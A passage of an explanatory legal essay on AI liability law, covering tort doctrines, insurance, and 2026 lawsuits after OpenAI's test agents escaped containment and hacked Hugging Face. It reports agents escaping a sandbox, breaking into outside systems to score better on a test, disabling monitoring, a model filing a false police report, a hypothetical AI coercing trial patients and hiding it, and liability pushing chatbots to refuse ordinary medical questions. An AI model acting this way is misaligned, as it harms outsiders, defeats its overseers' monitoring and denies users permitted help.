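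Judges sometimes relax the rules for proving causation. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a navy hospital had told a woman to take twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and an accident of that kind then happens, a court can infer that the act caused it. If a developer skipped a test for escapes shortly before its model escaped, that reasoning would make it hard for the developer to deny that skipping the test caused the escape.

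But these rules can discourage a developer from looking for danger. If a test finds a problem, future plaintiffs can use the result as evidence of causation, and a company that ignored it could face punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, as well as to defective products. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

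Weil wants courts to treat the training and deployment of unpredictable, uncontrollable AI systems in the same way. He thinks frontier AI is clearly not in common usage, because training it takes enormous computing power. He expects more argument over whether the risk is large enough. Under strict liability, plaintiffs would not have to identify a precaution that the developer failed to take. Strict liability would also reward developers for inventing new safeguards, while negligence law mostly requires them to use established ones.

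Ramakrishnan doubts that courts will agree. Courts have generally applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things and refused to apply it to sellers, such as gun dealers. The activity will also become more common as more companies learn to build dangerous models. And it is hard to say which abilities should count as abnormally dangerous. Most people would include the ability to attack a power grid autonomously, but the ability to find flaws in code can help defenders as well as attackers.

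Strict liability does not solve the judgment-proof problem and may make it worse. Suppose a developer with assets below $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other, which is more profitable, carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Ramakrishnan argues that under negligence law, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer was careful and save it from paying anything. This advantage exists only if jurors can tell good precautions from bad ones after a disaster and are willing to let the developer off.

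### Punitive damages for near misses

Since nobody can collect damages after the worst catastrophes, Weil proposes collecting them earlier, from accidents that could easily have been much worse.

His example is an AI system that has to recruit patients for a risky drug trial. It deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors. The drug injures 100 patients, causing each $100,000 in harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Divided among the 100 patients, that would give each another $20 million in punitive damages.

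In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), Weil gives a general formula for each plaintiff's punitive award:

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. C<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's compensation, and C<sub>T</sub> is all the compensable harm that the developer's conduct was expected to cause. The last ratio compares how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is linked to the catastrophic risk (E<sub>P</sub>) with the average for all compensable injuries (E<sub>A</sub>). In the drug trial, N is $2 billion, each patient suffered one-hundredth of the compensable harm, and the last ratio is 1, which gives $20 million.

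The last ratio matters because a developer might otherwise prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. For instance, it could add a phone line for patients' complaints but leave the system just as deceptive.

Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if developers expect few near misses, and the formula shows why. C<sub>T</sub> is *expected* harm, so each patient gets $20 million only if the injuries were practically certain when the company deployed the system. If the injuries had a one-in-ten chance of happening, the expected harm was $1 million, and the 100 patients would have to receive $20 billion in total. The rarer the near misses, the larger the awards must be, until the company can't pay those either.

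Some cases of this kind have already occurred. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is arguably one, since it harmed another company without becoming a catastrophe. But a jury would have to estimate how likely a catastrophe had been. In the drug trial, a jury that put the chance at 0.02% instead of 0.2% would cut the punitive damages by $1.8 billion. Weil suggests basing the estimate on tests of what a model can do and how readily it does it. He also argues that regulators have to make similar estimates, usually before an accident has revealed anything about the system.

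Existing law is a serious obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which a plaintiff could rarely prove after an AI accident. The US Constitution also limits their size. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld a $10 million award on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But in 2003 it indicated that awards should rarely be more than nine times the compensation, and Weil's would be 200 times. In 2007 it ruled that juries may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, who would include nearly all the victims of a catastrophe. A state legislature could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but it could not change the constitutional limits.

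### The nuclear model

Cristian Trout, a researcher on AI insurance, has proposed a system modeled on the liability rules for nuclear power. A frontier developer's liability for catastrophic accidents would be strict (victims would not have to prove carelessness), limited (the law would cap the total) and exclusive (only the developer would be liable, even if its suppliers or customers had contributed). The developer would have to carry insurance.

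Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators buy private insurance and share the cost of larger accidents, up to a legal limit. Weil thinks this is a poor model for AI because engineers know how to make nuclear plants safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. He argues that AI developers should therefore bear as much of the extreme risk as possible. A cap would also weaken their incentives. If the law limited the $500 billion developer's liability to $50 billion, its expected payment for the 0.1% risk would fall from $0.5 billion to $50 million.

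Trout's plan therefore depends on insurers making developers safer in ways that the threat of damages does not. An insurer can charge risky customers more, inspect them, pay for safety research, or refuse to cover them. But insurance creates moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else will pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) acknowledges that some insurers have underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information.

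Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders. Customers already avoid products that injure them, but they have less reason to punish a company for endangering strangers, and overconfident founders tend to underestimate rare disasters. He recommends a single specialized insurer for the few leading developers, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. A single insurer would not have to cut prices to compete, and each member of a mutual would have a reason to care about the others' safety. He would not let a developer meet the insurance requirement through a pure captive, an insurer owned by the developer. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in such insurance but did not fund the research.

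### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurers have so far preferred small AI risks that they can measure. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering businesses insurance against losses caused by chatbot errors, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, notes that these risks are relatively easy to insure because it is clear who lost money and how much.

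Other insurers have been trying to avoid AI claims. In 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude such claims, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A business that uses a chatbot may therefore have to buy separate insurance for injuries that its ordinary policy would once have covered.

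Frontier developers have little insurance compared with the harm they might do. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks in 2025, which would pay 0.003% of a $10 trillion loss. Anthropic warned in its 2026 prospectus that one incident could exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry, which suggests that buying more policies would not be enough. For nuclear accidents, governments sometimes pay the losses above private insurers' limits. Tran questions whether taxpayers should do the same for AI companies' private risks.

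### What courts and legislatures could change

Courts can adopt some of these repairs as cases come up. Ramakrishnan suggests allowing juries to infer negligence without further evidence when a model malfunctions badly, for instance by encouraging a user's suicide. Courts already apply a similar rule to the kinds of accidents that usually result from negligence. His views may carry weight with judges because he is helping lead a project on civil liability for AI at the American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements.

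Other reforms need a statute. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that failed to investigate a danger or hire independent evaluators. The extra damages would give developers a reason to run tests even though the results might help plaintiffs. After a catastrophe, directors who had not hired such evaluators could be personally liable.

| Repair | Could a court adopt it? | Main difficulty |
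|---|---|---|
| Inferring carelessness from a serious malfunction | Yes | Deciding what counts as a malfunction |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous AI | Yes, though a statute would be clearer | The common-usage test, and judges' reluctance to apply the doctrine to sellers |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Possibly, but a statute is more likely | Constitutional limits on punitive damages |
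| Extra damages for failing to investigate | No | Political support |
| Compulsory insurance | No | Finding insurers willing to cover catastrophes |
| Capped and exclusive liability | No | Deciding who pays above the cap |

Even where a court has the power to act, a statute has the advantage of applying before anyone is hurt. Courts have to wait for a case, and developers may not know the rule until an appeal ends years later.

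### Whether liability would make developers too cautious

The main objection to stricter liability is that developers don't collect all the benefits of their products. If a chatbot identifies a rare disease, the patient may gain years of life, while the developer gets only a monthly subscription fee. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would pay for every wrong diagnosis that caused harm, even if the diagnosis was reasonable, and might therefore make the chatbot refuse medical questions. Ramakrishnan compares this with vaccines, whose makers probably left the market or cut production because of lawsuits.

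Weil replies that the government can subsidize AI's wider benefits directly, and that developers can often reduce risks without giving up much. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not solve the problem, because a developer could take the money and still lower its liability by making its chatbot refuse requests. Ramakrishnan has the better argument about everyday uses. His objection is weaker against a rule limited to catastrophic risks, since users usually lose little if a developer spends another month checking whether a model can help make a pathogen.

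AI Frontiers warns that judges without technical expertise could shape the industry by accident and that small companies could not keep up with different rules in every state. An economic model by Chen and colleagues supports using both liability and regulation. In the model, making developers pay more than the harm they cause in ordinary accidents can benefit society, but regulation can work better against extreme risks.

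Ramakrishnan concludes that no liability rule will be enough, and wants regulators or independent experts to be able to check developers' work before harm occurs. Weil would still rely mainly on liability, but would require developers to carry more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities increase. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough money to insure itself could not deploy the model. Under both plans, a developer would have to satisfy someone outside the company before taking the largest risks.

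## Public nuisance and computer-access law after the Hugging Face attack

California law already gives outsiders a way to challenge how a developer tests an unreleased model. Plaintiffs began using it in September 2026, after experimental OpenAI agents broke into another company's computers. An advocacy group sued under the state's anti-hacking statute. Seven weeks later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued for public nuisance, an old doctrine about dangers to the community. Both asked for a court order changing how OpenAI runs its business, including how it tests models, rather than compensation.

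### The escape and the attack

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could hack. It ran the model as agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, inside a research environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. It left out the filters that stop its released models from doing risky cyber work, presumably because they would have kept the test from measuring what the model could do.

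In July, OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face. The AI safety group suing OpenAI alleges that they broke in to get data that would help them score better on a test (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The group says about 700 agents took part (ABC News, 2026, *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

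Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) gives the group's timeline, which draws heavily on OpenAI's technical report. Agents had found a way onto the internet by May 26, and a month later they took control of an internal software tool. OpenAI took the tool offline on July 5 and resumed the tests on July 7. The attack began on July 10.

OpenAI had not sold this model to anyone, so most of the law on defective products and misleading advertisements barely applies to the tests themselves. Hacking and nuisance law don't depend on a sale.

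### Three statutes in a chain

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29, the day after Florida asked a judge to stop the company from developing models without outside approval. LASST combined three laws because no single law gives an advocacy group a claim over a break-in at another company.

The illegality comes from section 502 of California's Penal Code, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly enter a computer system without permission, or to cause such an entry. Only an owner or lessee of the computers or data who has suffered a loss can bring a civil suit under it, and LASST owned nothing that the agents accessed.

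The right to sue comes from California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Courts read "unlawful" to cover violations of other laws, so almost any business practice that breaks another statute also breaks this one. In 1998 the state's Supreme Court let a private company sue a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to children, although the criminal statute the company relied on gave private parties no right to sue. Voters have since made standing harder to get, but courts still read "unlawful" this way. A private plaintiff who wins can get an injunction, and sometimes restitution, but no damages.

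Section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, better known by its bill number, AB 316, has been in force since January 2026. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defense "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". Without it, OpenAI could have argued that the agents did the hacking and that the company was their first victim. Because section 1714.46 is specific to AI, LASST's case does not rely only on general law.

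### Dozens of diverted hours

LASST has to show that it lost money or property because of OpenAI's conduct. It says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" from other projects to explain the attack to regulators, civil society groups and the public, and that it has given three briefings.

The California Supreme Court accepted this kind of injury in the doctors' case against Aetna. LASST diverted fewer hours than the doctors' association did, but its bigger problem is that it exists to deal with dangerous technology, so OpenAI can argue that briefing people about an AI incident was part of LASST's normal work. LASST's best answer is that it had planned other work for those weeks and can produce the calendar to show it.

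A federal court would probably be less receptive. In a 2024 case about the abortion drug mifepristone, the US Supreme Court held that an organization cannot create standing by spending money to gather information and campaign against the defendant's actions. That ruling does not bind state judges applying state law, so groups like LASST have a strong reason to sue in San Francisco Superior Court.

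### What OpenAI knew

Section 502 applies only to someone who acts knowingly, and LASST will probably find knowledge harder to prove than standing. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST alleges that the agents themselves knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

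LASST, citing a report by METR, a research nonprofit that studied the attack, says that some agents' written reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". But a company's knowledge normally means what its people knew, and an agent is not an employee. Section 502 makes parents liable in civil suits for hacking by their minor children but has no similar rule for software.

Section 1714.46 does not fill this gap, because it removes a defense, while knowledge is something the plaintiff must prove. OpenAI cannot avoid liability by arguing that the agents acted on their own, but it can still argue that nobody at the company knew what the agents were doing.

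The case may depend on what the staff knew and when. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes LASST's position that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and failed to rein them in. The July 7 restart is the strongest evidence for this. OpenAI can reply that knowing about trouble on an internal server is different from knowing that agents will break into another company. If a judge requires knowledge that the agents would enter Hugging Face in particular, LASST will almost certainly lose. It has a decent case if it need only show that staff knew the agents were getting into outside computers and let them continue. Willful blindness would also be enough, but courts usually reserve that term for someone who strongly suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it, so bad monitoring alone would not qualify.

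LASST also pleads that OpenAI's conduct was unfair, a claim that doesn't require a crime. It argues that OpenAI makes everyone else bear the burden of its unsafe decisions. As evidence, it cites a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organizations to treat cyber defense as an urgent priority. California's appeals courts disagree about how to test for unfairness in cases that don't involve competitors, so a judge would have some freedom in choosing the test.

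The order LASST requests would also mostly repeat the statute. It would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorization, including through its agents. If agents escaped again and nobody at OpenAI noticed, the company could say it had obeyed the order. An order that specified how to isolate a test and who must watch it would be far more useful. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes an injunction would push the whole industry to change its development practices.

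OpenAI calls Hugging Face "a serious incident" and the lawsuit "completely without merit". No ruling in the case appears to be public.

### Why Hugging Face had not sued

Hugging Face would have a much simpler case. As the owner of the computers, it could sue directly under California's section 502 and recover, among other things, what it spent checking its systems for damage. It could also sue under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if its losses were large enough, though that law generally requires intentional access. It would have about two years from the attack to sue under the federal law and about three under California's.

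Whitmer told WIRED that LASST went ahead because Hugging Face, "which is the obvious potential plaintiff", was not acting, and that there were "structural reasons" for this. One plausible reason is that Hugging Face's business depends on AI developers using its platform, so making an enemy of OpenAI could hurt it. A lawsuit would also let OpenAI's lawyers demand documents about Hugging Face's own security. The two companies may have settled privately, although there is no public sign of that.

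The same reluctance will probably recur, because the companies most exposed to escaped agents are often customers, suppliers or partners of the developers. If victims do not sue, enforcement falls to public officials, who do not need standing, and to groups whose standing is doubtful.

### California's complaint

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation on November 16, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), citing the BBC, reports that this appears to be the first suit by a US state over the attack. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code section that lets public officials abate (end) a public nuisance.

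The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and calls talk of "rogue" AI a science fiction fantasy. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were skilled at hacking and sometimes behaved deceptively or destructively, but removed their safeguards and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges deception, because OpenAI had assured the public that it strictly controlled and constantly monitored such tests.

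Much of this is still allegation, and OpenAI disputes some of it.

| Point | OpenAI's public position | California's allegation |
|---|---|---|
| The attack | Its agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face | The attack was the predictable result of putting growth before safety |
| Discovery | It learned from Hugging Face, days later | This reveals "alarming gaps" in its monitoring |
| Other incidents | Most were minor, with little or no effect | OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing |
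| The state's subpoenas | It has been transparent and responsive | It sent mostly public material and redacted documents |

The state says OpenAI itself admitted to the figure of 80, but the state has not published a list, so some of the incidents may be minor, such as an agent opening the wrong internal folder. The incidents the state does describe are more serious. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists attacks or intrusions involving RubyGems, a German website, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government sites. In another case, agents got administrator access to the OpenAI system that stores its passwords. OpenAI has also warned dozens of other organizations that agents had entered their systems, and the state says some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

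Bonta had opened an investigation and served a subpoena in September. The state says it received only "a smattering" of public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with Bonta's office entitles the office to quarterly meetings with senior staff, but those evidently didn't produce the records either. The lawsuit lets the state seek discovery, so OpenAI may have to hand over what it withheld from the investigation.

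The state wants an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and any profits from the allegedly risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If each of 80 escapes counted as one violation, the penalties could reach $200,000. If each of 700 agents in the July attack counted, they could reach $1.75 million. The deception claim could lead to much larger penalties, since a judge might count each person who received OpenAI's assurances. But for a company of OpenAI's size, the injunction matters more than the penalties.

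OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic, Meta and Google have indeed said that their models staged similar attacks, but this is a weak legal defense. In a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm, the owners argued that hardly anyone in the business carried a working radio. Judge Learned Hand held them liable anyway, because a whole industry can be careless. OpenAI could make better use of the argument when the court considers a remedy, by saying that restraining one company leaves the public exposed to the others.

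There was no reported ruling when Bot Mutiny covered the case on November 17, and OpenAI had not yet answered the complaint in court.

### What makes a nuisance public

A public nuisance interferes with something everyone shares, such as a road, a river or the safety of a town, while a private nuisance interferes with someone's use of their own land, as a neighbor's smoke can. California's Civil Code defines a public nuisance as one that affects "an entire community or neighborhood, or any considerable number of persons" at the same time.

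The state has to prove that OpenAI created or helped create a harmful condition, that the condition affects enough people, and that the interference is substantial and unreasonable. An interference is substantial if it would seriously bother an ordinary person. To decide whether it is unreasonable, a court weighs the seriousness of the harm against the social value of the conduct. The state does not have to show that anyone bought anything, or wait for an injured person to sue.

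OpenAI has an obvious argument that too few people were affected. Hugging Face is one company, and an intrusion into one company's systems is ordinarily a matter between it and the intruder. Even if the state adds RubyGems, Wikimedia and the Australian government, OpenAI could describe these as separate private injuries at different times, several of them far from California. The state's answer is that the testing program itself is the nuisance, because it endangers every computer connected to the internet. That argument fits the statute better, but it makes the case depend on danger rather than on damage already done.

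The social value of OpenAI's conduct is awkward for both sides to argue. OpenAI was measuring a dangerous ability, which safety advocates generally want developers to do. A developer that never tested whether its model could hack would have had no escape in July, but might have discovered the ability only after customers had the model. The state can accept this and still win by questioning what society gained from running the tests in an environment that had already leaked.

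### Lead paint and opioids

The best precedent for California began in 2000, when Santa Clara County sued the makers of lead paint. Nine other cities and counties later joined. The companies had long since stopped selling the paint, but it was still on the walls of old houses and poisoning children. After a trial in 2013, a judge ordered ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for inspecting homes and removing the hazard. An appeals court upheld the nuisance finding in 2017 but limited it to homes built before 1951, because it found no evidence that the companies had promoted the paint for indoor use after that. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

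The money was for abatement, which removes a hazard so that it does not injure anyone else. The appeals court distinguished this from damages, which compensate for past injuries. California wants something close to abatement from OpenAI. The companies were liable even though they no longer controlled the paint or the houses, because they had helped create the danger.

But the court relied on proof that the companies had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was hazardous. So knowledge matters in the nuisance case as well, although the state would only have to prove knowledge that a practice was dangerous, which is easier than proving knowledge that a particular break-in would occur, as LASST must. The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of earlier escapes. Discovery may show whether OpenAI ignored the signs, which would help prove knowledge, or missed them, which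 sounds more like carelessness.

In 2021, by contrast, the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson. A trial judge had ordered the company in 2019 to pay that amount toward abating the opioid crisis, on the theory that its misleading marketing had created a public nuisance. The state supreme court reasoned that selling a lawful product rarely violates a public right, that a manufacturer doesn't control a product after selling it, and that the company could otherwise be liable forever for how people used its drugs.

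Those reasons do little to weaken California's case. OpenAI had not sold the experimental model. The agents ran on systems that it controlled, or at least was responsible for controlling, and it could have switched them off. The tests were also recent, so the case does not involve liability for something a customer does decades later. The Oklahoma court said that Oklahoma's nuisance law had traditionally covered crimes and injuries connected with property, and breaking into computers can be a crime. The decision is a greater threat to Florida's case, because Florida treats ChatGPT itself, a product on the market, as a public nuisance (The Decoder, *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*).

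One of the Oklahoma court's worries does apply here. It thought judges who used nuisance law against a whole industry's products would end up making policy that legislatures should make. A California judge might have the same worry about deciding how much containment an AI test needs.

A later opioid case is more encouraging for the state. In 2022 a federal judge in San Francisco held Walgreens liable for public nuisance because its pharmacies had filled suspicious prescriptions without proper checks. Walgreens later agreed to pay the city $230 million. The company had failed to act on warning signs in its own operations, and California alleges roughly the same of OpenAI. However, the harm in San Francisco was visible in the streets and emergency rooms before the trial began.

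### Whether a future attack is a nuisance now

Courts can act against a nuisance before it hurts anyone. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* gives storing explosives in the middle of a city as an example of a public nuisance, and it requires only a threat of harm for an injunction.

The difficult question is how likely the harm must be. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), an Illinois village sued over a chemical waste site above an abandoned coal mine. Nothing serious had leaked, but experts testified that the ground would probably sink and release the chemicals. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close the site and dig up the waste because it found a substantial injury highly probable. One judge, Howard Ryan, agreed with the result but wanted to require a lower probability when the threatened harm is more severe. California courts don't have to follow either view.

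The difference between them could decide an AI case. Suppose Pellworth, the invented developer, has run 10,000 tests, and agents escaped in 80 of them. It plans 50,000 more under the same conditions, so it should expect about 400 further escapes. If one escape in 1,000 disables a hospital or a power company, the chance of at least one such disaster is about 33%. Under the Illinois majority's standard, a judge could order Pellworth to fix its containment because more break-ins are practically certain. The risk of a disaster would add little to the case under that standard, because a disaster is not highly probable. Under Ryan's sliding scale, a one-in-three chance of disabling a hospital or a power company would surely be enough for an order.

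The escapes of 2026 therefore changed what a plaintiff can prove. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported lawyers' doubts that anyone could sue to stop an AI disaster before it happened. California is asking a judge for something less ambitious, an order to prevent a repeat of a harm that has already happened at one company, by its own count more than 80 times in milder or similar forms.

OpenAI will argue that it has already fixed the problem. It says it has strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions. Against this, the state can point to OpenAI's report in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. A month later, according to the state, the company published research finding that models become harder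 to supervise as they become more capable.

If California wins, the most natural court order would require OpenAI to have an outside expert check the environment before any test of a hacking model, have a person watch while the model runs, and promptly notify anyone whose system an agent enters. This would reach further into development than any consumer case has so far, because it would govern a model months before release. It would not stop OpenAI from training a more capable model in a properly sealed environment. To block that training, the state would have to show that the training itself was the nuisance.

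### The suit against five developers

Four nonprofits are trying to show this in a lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI filed their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) on November 12. Their lawyers include Whitmer and Matthew Platkin, New Jersey's former attorney general. The nonprofits want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models.

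By suing all five companies, the plaintiffs avoid the complaint that they singled one out. They also cite incidents from outside OpenAI, including a false report that an Anthropic model made to the Philadelphia police. Like LASST, they need the Unfair Competition Law because a private party in California can sue directly over a public nuisance only if it has suffered a special injury of its own. The Unfair Competition Law may let them use nuisance as the "unlawful" practice, but each plaintiff still has to show that it lost money or property.

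Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. One is deploying systems that hack other people's computers, which section 502 may well forbid. Two others are developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and letting AI systems improve themselves. No general statute forbids either, so the plaintiffs must rely largely on nuisance claims, which depend on a catastrophe that has not happened.

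The plaintiffs' main evidence that a catastrophe is probable comes from the defendants' own executives. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. A 25% chance of global catastrophe would justify almost any order on Ryan's sliding scale, but it would not meet the ordinary standard, which requires the harm to be highly probable. Amodei was also estimating the risk from AI as a whole, and the plaintiffs would have to connect some part of that risk to what each company is doing now. By November 13, no defendant had filed a response, and there was no reported ruling.

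## Free speech, Section 230 and federal preemption as limits

A plaintiff can prove everything state law requires and still lose, because federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. AI developers have three main federal defenses. The First Amendment limits how the government, including a court awarding damages, can restrict or punish speech. Section 230, enacted in 1996, protects online services from liability for what other people post. Congress can also preempt state law on a whole subject, though it has not yet done so for AI.

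### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

No appeals court appears to have decided whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. The best-known ruling comes from Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as Futurism reported. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind most chatbots.) But she agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. That July she refused to certify an early appeal, and the case ended in a settlement in January 2026.

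Conway said only that she was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech at that stage. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, overstated the ruling by taking it to mean that the First Amendment "does not apply here".

The best argument for First Amendment protection for AI output is that governments could otherwise censor it. The free speech group FIRE warns in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people. The digital rights group EFF gives the example of a ban on chatbots that criticize the administration. EFF also argues that output can reflect choices made by the developer and the user. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, concludes that many chatbot outputs are protected speech.

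Courts will probably protect at least some chatbot output as speech, because the people reading it have free speech rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that restricted the delivery of Communist propaganda from abroad, and it relied on the rights of the Americans receiving the mail. The main argument against protection is that speech requires someone who means to say something, and nobody at the company chose the chatbot's words or even saw them.

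Even then, a developer could be liable for some of what its chatbot writes, because the First Amendment allows suits over wrongs such as fraud and defamation. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely described him as an embezzler. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI under ordinary defamation law, according to *The Listener's First Amendment*. She found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable reader would have taken the story as fact. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that OpenAI's efforts to reduce such errors also helped show that it had not been negligent.

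Google did worse in Delaware, where Judge Meghan Adams let a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck proceed in July 2026, again on ordinary defamation precedents (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). Starbuck alleges that Google's Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault. He also claims that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model, and says he learned this from the chatbot. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not reject it before discovery.

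### Why claims about testing and advertising are safer

Suppose Pellworth's chatbot tells a user that fasting cures diabetes, and the user dies. If the family argues that the chatbot should have given different advice, Pellworth has a serious free speech defense. That defense is very weak if they argue that Pellworth falsely advertised the chatbot as doctor-tested, because the First Amendment does not protect false advertising. If they argue that Pellworth skipped a routine safety test, they are challenging the company's conduct, although Pellworth would reply that the injury still came from words.

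Content is the hardest target for a lawsuit, as a 1991 Ninth Circuit case shows. Two people needed liver transplants after relying on a published guide to decide which mushrooms were safe to eat. The court rejected their product liability claim because product liability law does not cover the ideas in a book. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. On this reasoning, a chatbot that gives medical advice is less likely to count as a product than an agent that operates a boiler, which is closer to the chart.

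In 1997 another federal appeals court treated instructions for a crime differently, letting families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a reader followed it and murdered three people. The publisher had conceded, for purposes of its motion, that it meant to help criminals. AI developers are unlikely to concede that, so the case would help the victims of an AI-assisted attack less than it first appears.

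California's nuisance suit over the Hugging Face attack faces hardly any free speech problem, because breaking into a computer is not speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not stop New York officials from closing an adult bookstore as a nuisance when customers were using it for prostitution. By the same reasoning, a developer that produces speech has no special right to run dangerous tests.

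The remedy can create a free speech problem even where the claim does not. An order to seal off a test environment regulates conduct. Florida also objects to ChatGPT's use of the first person, but an order against that would be much more open to a free speech challenge, because it would tell OpenAI which words its product may use. A developer ordered to freeze training could argue that building a model is expression, as some courts have held that writing source code is. But nobody reads a model's billions of numerical weights to learn what the developer thinks, and the government can regulate what software does even when the code is protected.

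The First Amendment also limits when the government can force someone to speak, which raises a separate issue for disclosure laws. Musk's xAI has challenged a California statute that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. A federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. LASST, which is also suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, filed a brief in August 2026 comparing the summaries to ingredient labels. It expects the ruling to affect other AI transparency laws, including SB 53. General law is less exposed to this kind of challenge because a ban on deception lets a company say nothing about its training data, as long as what it does say is not misleading.

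### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Under Section 230, a court can't treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by "another information content provider". If someone defames a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue the person who wrote the post but not Meta, which owns Facebook.

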